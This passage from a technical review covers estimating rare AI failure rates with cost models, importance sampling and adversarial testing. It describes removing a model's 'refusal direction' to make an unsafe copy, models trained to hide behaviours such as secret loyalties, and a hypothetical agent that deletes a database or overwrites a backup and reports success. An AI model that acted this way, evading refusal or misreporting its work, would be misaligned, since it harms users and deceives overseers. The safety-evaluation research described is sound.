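The 422 false alarms also call for some caution, because Dai and colleagues reported about 85 percent accuracy for their later cost models on their own test data. That is hard to reconcile with 58 percent unless the version, the cut-off or the test data differed. Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the comparisons, which they say outnumber the safety labels and can push a safe answer's score above zero. In their worked example with five answers, a safe answer scores +0.1. However, Dai and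 colleagues' published loss counts an answer's label once for every comparison it appears in. With that weighting, the same answer scores −0.45, which is still safe. The false alarms may be real, but Pandit and colleagues' explanation does not fit the published formula.

Pandit and colleagues also trained a policy against the CS-RLHF cost model and had people check its answers. The cost model passed 898 of 1,000 answers, but people judged 56 of those unsafe, so anyone relying on the passes would have missed unsafe answers to at least 5.6 percent of the prompts. Among answers from a Safe RLHF policy, which had been trained against the other cost model, it passed 786, of which 72 were unsafe. Training against the CS-RLHF model therefore did not make unsafe answers more common among its passes, but the passes were still not evidence that failures were rare.

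### What a high-confidence guarantee covers

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, works in three steps:

1. It sets aside part of the prompts for a safety test.
2. It trains a policy on the rest, with a deliberately strict limit on the average cost score.
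3. It scores the policy's answers to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on the average: the sample mean plus a margin based on the spread of the scores. It returns the policy only if the bound is within the limit τ, and otherwise returns no solution.

Under the theorem, the chance of returning a policy with E[U] > τ is at most δ, which the user chooses. E[U] is the learned cost model's average score over prompts from the tested distribution and the policy's answers to them. The guarantee doesn't cover the true cost, the share of answers above a threshold, or any single answer. If 99 percent of answers score −1 and 1 percent score +50, the average is −0.49, so the policy can pass with τ = 0 however large the test is.

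The limit is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels, so the training does not place zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. An average cost below zero therefore does not mean that the typical answer is safe.

The proof assumes independent samples, a normally distributed sample mean and the same mix of prompts in use as in the test. Normality is a reasonable assumption for scores that stay in a moderate range, but it can fail badly for true costs. Suppose one task in 100,000 costs 1,000,000 and every other task costs −1. The true average is about +9, but a test of 4,000 tasks has a 96 percent chance of containing no high-cost tasks, in which case the sample average is −1 with no spread.

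In the experiment, δ was 10 percent, and none of 30 trials returned a policy that exceeded the limit. This puts the failure rate below about 10 percent, which is consistent with the theorem. The same cost model supplied the scores for training, the safety test and this final check, so the result cannot reveal harm that the model misses.

The company could keep its procedure but replace each score with 1 if it exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The average would then be the flagged rate, and an exact binomial bound would avoid the normal assumption. To put an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on that rate, the company would need about 300,000 tasks with none flagged. To convert the flagged rate into a failure rate, it would also need the sensitivity of an independent judge. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also moves away from the average, by training the policy to give high cost scores less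 probability than a reference policy does. This controls the whole distribution of scores, but the scores still come from the learned model.

### Checks on the high scores and the misses

The most direct check is to have people label outcomes in bands of rising score. If the share of real failures rises with each band, high scores are informative about harm. If it levels off or falls in the top band, model error is probably producing the most extreme scores. The labeled outcomes should come from the policy under test. In a comparison of reward models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a separate benchmark predicted which one would train a better language model much less reliably than accuracy on the training prompts did. To estimate a tail rate from the bands, the tester must also assume that few failures have low scores, or have people label a random sample of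 low-scoring outcomes.

Before a policy trains against the model, the informative cases are failures that the model scores as safe. Luo and colleagues look through the initial policy's attempts for any kind of failure that scores better than the outcomes it could replace. They used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong-block stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in the arrangement they picked but did not increase in the other two. Their predictions were correct in all nine studies where they ran the check. The check requires the initial policy to already produce the failure often enough to be seen, which is unlikely for an event as rare as 1 in 100,000.

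A tester with few labels can train several cost models and look for outcomes on which they disagree. *BCPPO* (2026) uses this disagreement to flag predictions based on little data, and explicitly does not treat it as a tail probability. The check assumes that the models make different mistakes. If five models each miss 10 percent of failures independently, only 1 failure in 100,000 is missed by all five. But if they learned from the same labels to miss the same failures, all five miss the same 10 percent and show no disagreement. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to send a log to a human reviewer, but a log can still be harmful when the models agree.

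The company can also test the cost model on milder failures, which are easier to verify. It can compare backups to find every loss that engineers restored within an hour and every loss that took up to a day, then measure the model's sensitivity on each group. A drop from 95 to 80 percent between the groups would be a clear warning about permanent losses. A steady 95 percent would support a claim about permanent losses only if they look like larger versions of the mild ones in the logs. They may look different if, for instance, the agent deletes the backup and then records a successful clean-up. Robometer's results show how far this assumption can fail, since it ranked the common failures below successes 91 percent of the time but the wrong-drawer failures only 54 percent of the time.

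## Importance sampling from a policy made to fail more often

If the company's agent loses data in only 1 task in 100,000, the company would have to run a great many tasks to observe failures, even with a flawless judge. Importance sampling reduces that number by testing a different policy, called the proposal, which fails far more often. It then divides the weight of each failure by how many times more likely that failure was under the proposal than under the original agent. For a language model, the proposal can be a copy of the same model with its tendency to refuse partly removed.

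### Scaling the failures back down

Let P(x) be the probability that the agent produces a particular run x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if the run is a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. The second sum is the average of w(x)h(x) over runs of the proposal, so a tester can draw n runs from the proposal and compute

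estimate = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) h(x_i)

This estimate averages exactly p over repeated experiments, for any n. The only requirement, called the support condition, is that Q(x) is above zero for every failure the agent can produce.

Suppose an altered copy of the database agent loses data in half of its tasks, and each failing run is 50,000 times as likely with the copy as with the original agent. Each failure then has a weight of 1/50,000. In 1,000 tasks the copy fails about 500 times, so the estimate of the original agent's failure rate is 500 × (1/50,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 3 percent. Testing the original agent directly would take 100 million tasks to reach the same precision.

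Real proposals do not raise every failure by the same factor, and the variance depends on how uneven the factors are:

variance = (1/n) × [Σ P(x) w(x) h(x) − p²]

The sum is large when the agent is fairly likely to produce some failure that the proposal seldom produces. It is smallest for the ideal proposal, Q*(x) = P(x)h(x)/p, which produces only failures, in the same proportions as the agent does. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly because it requires knowing p, but practical methods try to approximate it. A bad proposal can be worse than not using importance sampling at all. Owen (2018) warns in his lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

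Weights can vary enormously in long runs, because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each thing the model wrote. The probabilities of the database's replies cancel because they are the same whichever model sent the command, as *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows. A common measure of how much this variation reduces the value of the sample is the effective sample size, which the course notes *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction* give as n/(1 + Var(w)). If each of 200 independent steps typically changes the weight by 10 percent, 1,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 135. If the typical change is 30 percent, the effective sample size is less than one.

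### The cross-entropy method

Testers usually pick the proposal from a family with a few adjustable settings. The cross-entropy method looks for the settings that bring it closest to the ideal Q*, as measured by KL divergence. It starts with too few failures to learn from, so it begins with milder outcomes and works up. Corso and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Draw runs from the current proposal and calculate their weights.
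2. Sort the runs by severity and set a temporary threshold that a fixed share of them, such as the worst tenth, exceeds.
3. Choose the settings θ that maximise Σ w(x_i) h(x_i) log Q_θ(x_i), where h uses the temporary threshold. These settings make the bad runs as probable as possible, with each run counted by its weight.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one, then estimate p.

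The search for a proposal policy needs a graded score, such as a cost model's output, to sort outcomes by severity. If the score ranks severe outcomes wrongly, the search can choose a poor proposal. The final estimate is still unbiased if its failure labels are correct, but its variance may be very large.

Making failures more common is not enough to make the estimate more precise. Take the earlier example in which migrations make up 1 percent of tasks and fail once in 10,000, while other tasks fail once in a million. About half of all failures happen in migrations. If the company can adjust only the mix of tasks, the cross-entropy method will make half of the test tasks migrations. Failures become 25 times as common, but the estimate is no more precise than one from direct testing, because the other half of the failures happen in ordinary tasks. The company now samples those tasks half as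 often and counts each of their failures double. To do much better, it has to change how the agent behaves within a task.

### An unsafe copy of a language model

Angell and colleagues make a model fail more often with activation steering, which edits the numbers passed between the model's layers (its activations) as it writes and needs no retraining. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and compute the difference between the two groups' average activations at several layers and positions. They then use another 64 requests to pick the difference that best captures refusal. Removing part of this "refusal direction" from every layer makes the model more willing to give harmful answers. Removing more of it increases the harm but makes the answers less like the original model's.

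Two other settings keep the proposal close to the original model. With mixing, the tester draws each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities. With switching, the steered model writes only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. Every ratio after the switch is 1, so the weight depends only on those first tokens. Switching suits refusals, since a model that has begun to comply will often continue. The researchers chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point using the cross-entropy objective on a tenth of the requests, then used the same proposal for all the requests.

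They tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests described earlier, with five small open models. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 answers by the proposal with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 answers from the original model. Most estimates agreed closely. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers sampled directly would have only a 5 percent chance of including any harmful ones. The reduction is far smaller than in the database example, where the weights were all equal.

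The method also worked for flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts, both in response to innocent requests. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, in tests of two models with 20 leading questions for each kind of misbehaviour. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

### What the reference could check

A reference sample of 10,000 answers is too small to confirm very low estimates. For one request to the model Phi-4, importance sampling estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 1 in 200 billion. Even if all 10,000 reference answers were harmless, they would only put the rate below 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times higher. An estimate that low also means that the proposal was at least 200 million times more likely than Phi-4 to write any harmful answer it produced. The proposal may have found only harmful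 answers that Phi-4 would almost never write, and missed others that Phi-4 is more likely to write.

Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference rate was zero. By their counts, only 27 percent of requests to Phi-4 and 18 percent of those to Olmo-3-7B produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so the Olmo comparison uses only about 56 requests. Leaving out the zeros can make the method look worse as well as better. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the reference sample happens to include one harmful answer, the reference rate is 1 in 10,000, and a correct estimate looks ten times too low. Even a reference rate of 1 in 1,000 is based on just ten harmful answers and is uncertain by a factor of about two. The experiment is good evidence for rates of 1 in 10,000 and above but provides very little evidence for rates far below that.

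Because these estimates take less compute, the researchers could measure how much wording matters. They had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more provocative. The request for which Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² had a paraphrase with an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such gaps, so they also sampled 100 answers directly for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and to 61 percent of the worst paraphrases.

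Each of these estimates is for one fixed request, but the company needs the average over its tasks. A proposal that changes only the agent's behaviour does not help the company find rare tasks. Suppose the whole tail rate of 1 in 100,000 comes from 1 task in 10,000, on which the agent fails a tenth of the time. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of including none of these, however precisely the company estimates the failure rate on each sampled task. Testers can also reweight situations, as Uesato and colleagues do.

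The method also requires the model's weights, to steer it, and its output probabilities, to weight the answers. An outside tester of a commercial model normally has neither. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies, but they estimate rates over prompts generated from another model's vocabulary and warn that these are not estimates of rates in real use.

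### An estimate ten times too low with a narrow error bar

Suppose the database agent can lose data in two ways. It deletes the wrong database in 1 task in 100,000 (failure A), and it overwrites a good backup with a damaged one and reports success in 9 tasks in 100,000 (failure B). The true tail rate is therefore 10 in 100,000. The company steers a copy of the agent towards destructive commands, and the copy commits failure A in half of its tasks but failure B in only 1 in a million.

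The support condition holds, because the copy can commit both failures. Each A has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, and each B has a weight of 0.00009/0.000001, or 90. With 1,000 draws, two results are likely enough to matter:

| | No B drawn | One B drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 99.9 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100 |
| Reported standard error, relative to the estimate | 3 percent | 100 percent |
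| Share of the estimate from the largest weight | 0.2 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| Effective number of failures | 500 | 1 |

The estimator is unbiased, since the two results average out to the true rate. But 999 companies in 1,000 would report a tenth of the true rate, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.06 in 100,000, and the remaining company would report 900 times the true rate. Estimating the rate including B with a typical error of 10 percent takes 81 million draws from the proposal, whereas direct testing takes a million.

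The usual diagnostics are the effective sample size and the largest weight. Both show when an estimate depends on a few heavily weighted draws, so they would reveal the problem in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column they look excellent, because they use only the runs the tester drew, none of which contains failure B. The tester can also check whether the weights of all draws, including harmless ones, average about 1. Missing B lowers that average by 0.00009, which is too little to detect when chance alone moves it by about 0.03.

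Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that importance sampling can miss most failures and still look accurate, even in a very simple system. In one case of their theorem, a system fails when an input drawn from a bell curve is more than 4 standard deviations above average or more than 3.6 below. About five sixths of the failures are on the low side. A proposal centred at +4 produces a low-side failure about once in 70 trillion draws, so the estimate is almost certainly about a sixth of the true rate. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error the tester sees grows slowly.

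In practice, standard methods can underestimate the failure rate when a system can fail in more than one way. Corso and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes and drops it, to the left or to the right, about twice in 100,000 attempts. In ten trials of 50,000 samples each, the cross-entropy method with one proposal gave estimates that averaged 52 percent too low and varied little between trials, as would happen if it had found only one side. A reinforcement learning version averaged 51 percent too low with one proposal, but only 4 percent too low with two, which came to specialise in one side each. Nobody knows how many proposals would be enough for a language model.

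Defensive sampling, a partial safeguard, takes some of the draws from the unaltered agent. If half of the runs come from it, no weight can exceed 2, and the method needs at most about twice as many runs as direct testing. However, it finds B no faster than those unaltered runs would alone. In the example, 500 of them would still miss B 96 percent of the time. Angell and colleagues' mixing is a weaker safeguard because it blends the models at every token. A half-and-half blend limits each token's ratio to 2, but the limit for a 100-token answer is 2^100.

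Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate, but it is unlikely to overestimate it by a large factor. An estimate that is never negative and correct on average has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding 20 times the true rate. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is at least 1 in 20,000, even if the proposal missed some kinds of failure. It gives no matching upper bound. A high estimate can thus give a company good reason to hold back a release, but a low one needs support from other evidence, such as results on ordinary tasks. If the estimate is 1 in 100,000 but the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the company should expect about three failures in 30,000 ordinary tasks, where the estimate predicts 0.3.

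Methods without a separate proposal avoid some of this trouble. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) let the original model write every token. At intervals they group the unfinished answers by signals inside the model, copy the answers in groups that have few, and divide each answer's weight among its copies. The same answers still give an unbiased estimate if the tester later changes the definition of failure, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may seldom produce failures that meet the new one. But an unbiased estimate can be too low in most runs, and if the signals do not pick out the openings that lead to B, the method will produce B little more often than ordinary sampling does.

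### Dominating points and a certified upper bound

A good proposal has to cover every important kind of failure. For inputs that follow a bell curve, dominating points make this requirement precise. A dominating point is the most likely failure-causing input in its part of the failure region, and a full set of them accounts for every failure. In the example with limits at +4 and −3.6, those two values are the dominating points.

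Arief and colleagues state conditions under which a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each dominating point, has an "efficiency certificate". This means that the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows no faster than a power of log(1/p), where p is the failure rate. Direct testing needs a number of runs proportional to 1/p. If p falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion, log(1/p) only doubles, but direct testing needs 100,000 times as many runs.

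Nobody can read the dominating points of a neural network off its design. Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, or Deep-PrAE, therefore gives up on the exact rate and estimates an upper bound:

1. The tester runs the system on a first batch of inputs, from any rare-event method, and records which ones cause failures.
2. Each harmless input rules out a block of others. This relies on a condition called orthogonal monotonicity: if an input causes a failure, so does any input that is at least as extreme in every respect. If a car copes when the vehicle ahead brakes at strength 3 and then at strength 4, it must also cope with braking that is no harder at either moment.
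3. The tester trains a neural network to recognise failures and makes it stricter until every input it passes lies in the blocks already ruled out. The inputs it flags form an outer approximation, which contains all the real failures and some harmless inputs.
4. An exact search finds all the dominating points of the outer approximation. This is possible because the network's boundary consists of flat pieces. The tester then uses the mixture to estimate how often an input falls in the approximation.

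The certificate now guarantees that the probability of the estimate falling below (1 − ε)p is at most δ, where δ is a small chosen probability and ε is a chosen margin. A poorly trained network loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

In a two-dimensional test with two dominating points, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50 percent too low, though its reported error was below 5 percent for most settings. Splitting gave estimates that were 30 to 40 percent too low. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value, even though its first batch came from the faulty cross-entropy run. Using the blocks from step 2 without the network gave 64 dominating points and an upper bound up to a hundred times looser.

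The group also simulated a car following a human driver who changes speed at random 15 times in a minute. Direct sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, so there was no reference value to compare the estimates with. The bounds were consistent with each other. Two simpler methods probably gave estimates that were too low, since other estimates were higher.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the method from bell curves to other inputs with thin tails. It also tests the method on a failure region that surrounds a five-dimensional ball and has infinitely many dominating points. At a true rate of about 1 in 85 million, the cross-entropy method's estimates were too low with 25, 50 and 75 bell curves, again with small reported errors, while Deep-PrAE's upper bounds stayed above the true rate. In a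 ten-step random walk, its upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true rate.

The bounds can be much looser in realistic problems. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) compared them with direct sampling. For a simulated car with one vehicle cutting in ahead and another close behind, the crash rate was about 2 in 100,000 and the bound was 5.3 times too high. For a network that reads traffic signs in noisy images, the error rate was about 2 in a million and the bound was 14.3 times too high. The 14.3 figure is rough, because a reference of a million samples would contain only about two errors. A bound 14.3 times too high would reject a system whose true rate was a tenth of the limit. A version without the outer approximation came within 2 percent of the reference in both tests, but it does not protect against missed failures. In the traffic-sign test,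 the search for dominating points ran for 72 hours and stopped at 100 points, although there were far more. A proposal that leaves some out is no longer certified.

A language model agent does not meet these conditions, because the company has no formula for the distribution of its customers' requests, and the requests have no obvious order in which a more extreme one is always at least as dangerous. Arief and colleagues suggest training a mapping from the inputs to a space where such an order holds, but the company would have to show that the order also holds for failures nobody has seen.

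### False alarms with large weights

So far we have assumed that h(x) is correct. If a judge supplies it instead, the weighted estimate equals, on average, the flagged rate under normal use, as in direct testing, because reweighting corrects for the change of policy but not for the judge's errors. For the database judge, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the flagged rate is still about a hundred times the true rate.

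In a small sample, a single false alarm can greatly inflate the estimate. In the earlier example where failure A is the only kind and the proposal fails in half of its tasks, each real failure has a weight of 0.00002. Each harmless run has a weight of about 2, because the proposal makes harmless runs half as common as they are in normal use. A false alarm is a harmless run, so it counts as much as 100,000 real failures. In 1,000 draws, the company has a 61 percent chance of getting no false alarms, in which case the estimate is 0.9 in 100,000. Otherwise the estimate is at least 200 in 100,000.

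A person should first read the flagged run with the largest weight. If that run is about as likely under normal use as under the proposal, it is either a false alarm or a very important failure. The company can also have people read all of the roughly 450 flagged runs to remove the false alarms.

People can check for failures the judge missed with almost as little work. About 50 of the 550 unflagged runs are real failures, so reading all 550 lets reviewers measure the judge's sensitivity, counting each failure by its weight. In ordinary traffic, the company needed about 300,000 reviews to bound the misses. This reduction in reviews applies only to failures that the proposal produces. A model steered towards destruction may delete a database more blatantly than the agent would, so a judge that catches 90 percent of the steered model's failures may catch a smaller share of the agent's.

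## Generating adversarial scenarios and turning them into rates

Adversarial search can help a company find the rare tasks on which an agent fails, whereas steering the agent does not. It leaves the agent unchanged and varies the situation, moving towards cases where the agent fails. Some searches find failures thousands of times faster than random testing, but turning those failures into a tail rate is a separate and harder problem.

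### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any situation in which the system fails. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing situation that normal use would produce most often. Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all failing situations, and only this gives a tail rate. The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total. If 10,000 different situations each cause a failure and each occurs once in a billion tasks, the tail rate is 1 in 100,000, even though each situation has a probability of only 1 in a billion.

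Finding a failure proves only that the tail rate is above zero, unless the tester also knows how common the situation is. Suppose one customer task in a million contains a particular backup script, and the agent deletes the database in half of those tasks. Then p is at least 1 in 2 million. Failures of other kinds raise this lower bound, but finding more of them never gives an upper bound. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also notes that falsification methods, which search for failures, often converge on a single one.

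Readers can easily mistake the percentages that search tools report for tail rates. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) inserts hostile vehicles into recorded traffic and reports a "collision rate", the chance that the inserted vehicle hits its target. This rate measures how well the generator works. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) adds two measures: whether the generated failures resemble the most common real ones, and how much of the real variety they cover. A generator that produced the same crash every time would have a 100% failure rate but very poor coverage. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a review, criticizes some researchers for publishing failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect real outcomes.

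### What a failed search is worth

A search that finds nothing is good evidence against a flaw only if it would probably have found one. The power of a search is the chance that it finds a flaw when there is one. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that a flaw exists by one minus the power. If a company starts at even odds, finding nothing leaves about a 5 percent chance of a flaw when the power is 95 percent, and a 39 percent chance when the power is 35 percent.

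In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an audit finds a flaw by planting the flaws themselves. They trained 56 versions of an open model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58 percent with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

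Power varied widely between flaws. Using chat alone, the investigator identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. With transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, the counts were 37 and 41. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training against confessing. A developer who doesn't know how a real flaw arose can't tell which figure applies. Several planted behaviours also appear in ordinary replies, so the power to detect a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks is presumably much lower.

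Power can even be zero if the auditor refuses to take part. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing auditors either refuse to play malicious users or fail to get the target to do harmful work, which makes estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used GPT-5.6 Sol as an auditor, but the provider's safeguards blocked its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk in two of their three set-ups for testing harmful compliance. They left that auditor out of the analysis. Counting the blocked audits as passes would have made the targets look safe.

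### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

When an agent almost never fails, random testing produces few failures for a search to learn from. Agents fail much more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues, whose 2018 paper is the founding work on this problem for learned agents, used records of those early failures. They trained a network, f(x), on them to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation x and the stage of training. This required no new runs because the records already existed.

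To find a failure, they draw many situations from the input distribution, run the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat. To estimate the rate, they sample more broadly:

1. Draw a situation from the input distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discard it without running the agent. This is rejection sampling.
3. Run the agent on each situation kept, and count any failure as 1/√f(x).
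4. Multiply the average count by the average of √f(x) over a large number of ordinary situations.

Sampling situations in proportion to the square root of their failure probability minimises the variance of the estimate when the tester can choose the situation but not the chance events that follow. Suppose 1 percent of database tasks are risky and fail once in 100 runs, while the rest fail once in a million. With a perfect predictor, the tester would keep a tenth of the risky tasks and a thousandth of the others, so about half of the runs would be on risky tasks. Direct testing would need about 26 times as many runs for the same precision. If the tester only wanted to find one failure, running risky tasks alone would find it about 99 times faster than direct testing.

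Uesato and colleagues saw a larger gap in their experiments with the simulated humanoid and with a simulated racing car that had to avoid the walls:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs to find a failure, median agent | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided runs to find a failure, median agent | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up in finding a failure | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Random runs to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
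| Guided runs to estimate the rate | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up in estimating the rate | 14 times | 34 times |

The researchers aimed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three at 95 percent confidence. Measured in hours, including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The estimates also helped the researchers choose between agents. Of 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, 36 never failed under random testing, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing identified an agent more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

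The researchers could check their estimates against millions of random runs, but a company with a rare failure doesn't have that many. If the predictor greatly underestimates the risk of some kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, as with the overwritten backup in the importance sampling example. Uesato and colleagues reduce this danger for the humanoid by using a predictor that assigns higher risks to situations unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running a random test alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing but helps only if the random test finds failures.

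### Whether earlier agents fail in the same ways

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. The predictor only has to get the relative risks of different situations right. If training makes every situation a thousand times safer, the predicted risks are all a thousand times too high, but the error cancels out. If training instead removes one kind of failure and leaves another, the predictor will direct the tests to the wrong situations.

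Uesato and colleagues' results offer some support for this. They also replayed the exact situations that had caused failures in training. Replaying found no failures in driving, where few of those situations belonged to the input distribution, and none for one of the five humanoids. The predictor still found failures quickly in both domains, so it had learned something more general than which situations had caused failures before.

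Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the predictor on a car that learns to brake for an obstacle. They found that the predictor's performance varied widely with the training process, because an agent does not improve steadily and its earlier failures may not resemble its later ones. Even so, the predictor found a failure in 6 runs on average on an ordinary road, while random testing took 10,738. With a slippery patch on the road, the predictor took 36 runs and random testing took 22,252.

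They also tried drawing new situations from a mixture of bell curves fitted to the old failures. This took 4 runs on average with the slippery patch but 3,991 without it. They attribute the difference to how far the training data lay from the final agent's failures. A poor match only slows a search for failures, but it may make an estimate of the failure rate far too low, with no sign of the error.

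For a language model agent, the assumption is weakest for failures that require skill. An early version of the database agent may be unable to rewrite a deployment script to bypass a safeguard, so its records will contain no examples of this failure.

### Background drivers trained to cause crashes

Danger on real roads often develops from what other drivers do during the trip, so choosing the starting situation is not enough. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated cars around the one under test to cause crashes. A traffic model fitted to recordings of real driving gives the probability of each manoeuvre for every car, ten times a second. A formula identifies the car and manoeuvre most likely to cause a crash within about a second. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre, while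 all the other cars follow the traffic model. Each crash gets an importance weight that corrects for the changed probabilities. Because only one car departs from the model, and only at selected moments, most of the ratios that make up the weight are close or equal to 1. This limits how widely the weights vary in long runs.

Training such a network is difficult because most driving is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning removes the states in which no manoeuvre would change the chance of a crash and connects the rest. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, this removed 99.8 percent of the time steps from the training data. Feng and colleagues prove that this leaves the learning signal correct on average and makes it less noisy. When they trained cars simply to cause as many crashes as possible, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version did.

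In the highway test, 0.3 percent of adversarial runs ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. After reweighting, the estimate agreed with the result of 234 million ordinary runs. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 adversarial runs instead of 190 million ordinary ones, which made testing 2,100 times faster. For 25-kilometre trips, it was about 940 times faster.

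The highest speed-up, about 10⁵, comes from tests in which a real car on a track reacted to virtual traffic. The estimates took 156 and 117 runs to reach a precision that would have required more than 20 million runs in ordinary traffic. However, the researchers used a simplified traffic model for these tests because the full one would still have required around 10,000 laps, so the 10³ figures are a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

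Feng and colleagues also found that an adversary can learn to avoid causing certain crashes, which makes the estimated rate too low. Training penalises crashes that have large weights, because they make the estimate noisy. An adversary that learns only from its own runs can avoid the penalty by no longer causing those crashes. The researchers prevented this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1 percent of the time.

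### What the traffic model has to get right

Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that the estimate equals, on average, what ordinary driving in the same simulated traffic would give. If the simulated drivers run red lights half as often as real ones, reweighting does not correct the difference.

The same group has since tried to match its simulated traffic to crash records. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues make simulated drivers occasionally ignore one of their six nearest neighbours. They adjust how often each kind of human error occurs until the mix of crash types matches the records. The adjustment assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors, which is true only for small changes, so they repeat it in small steps. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of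 Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, but the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics. The records also describe people driving among other people, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, over about 3,500 simulated laps. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Crashes at that rate are not rare events, so the result doesn't show how well the method works near the human rate. The researchers also gave the program the true positions of all other road users, so the estimate leaves out crashes that start with a perception error.

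In the same study's separate tests of chosen scenarios, Autoware hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 percent of cases. The researchers had concentrated these cases where the risk was high, so this search result could be very different from the actual collision rate.

A collision is also only a proxy for the true cost. The crash rate counts a collision at 3 miles an hour the same as one at 40, so Liu and colleagues report the speed difference at impact separately. Their tests also found that Autoware could get stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path, a fault that its developers then fixed. The crash rate doesn't include a stuck car unless something hits it, even if the car blocks an ambulance.

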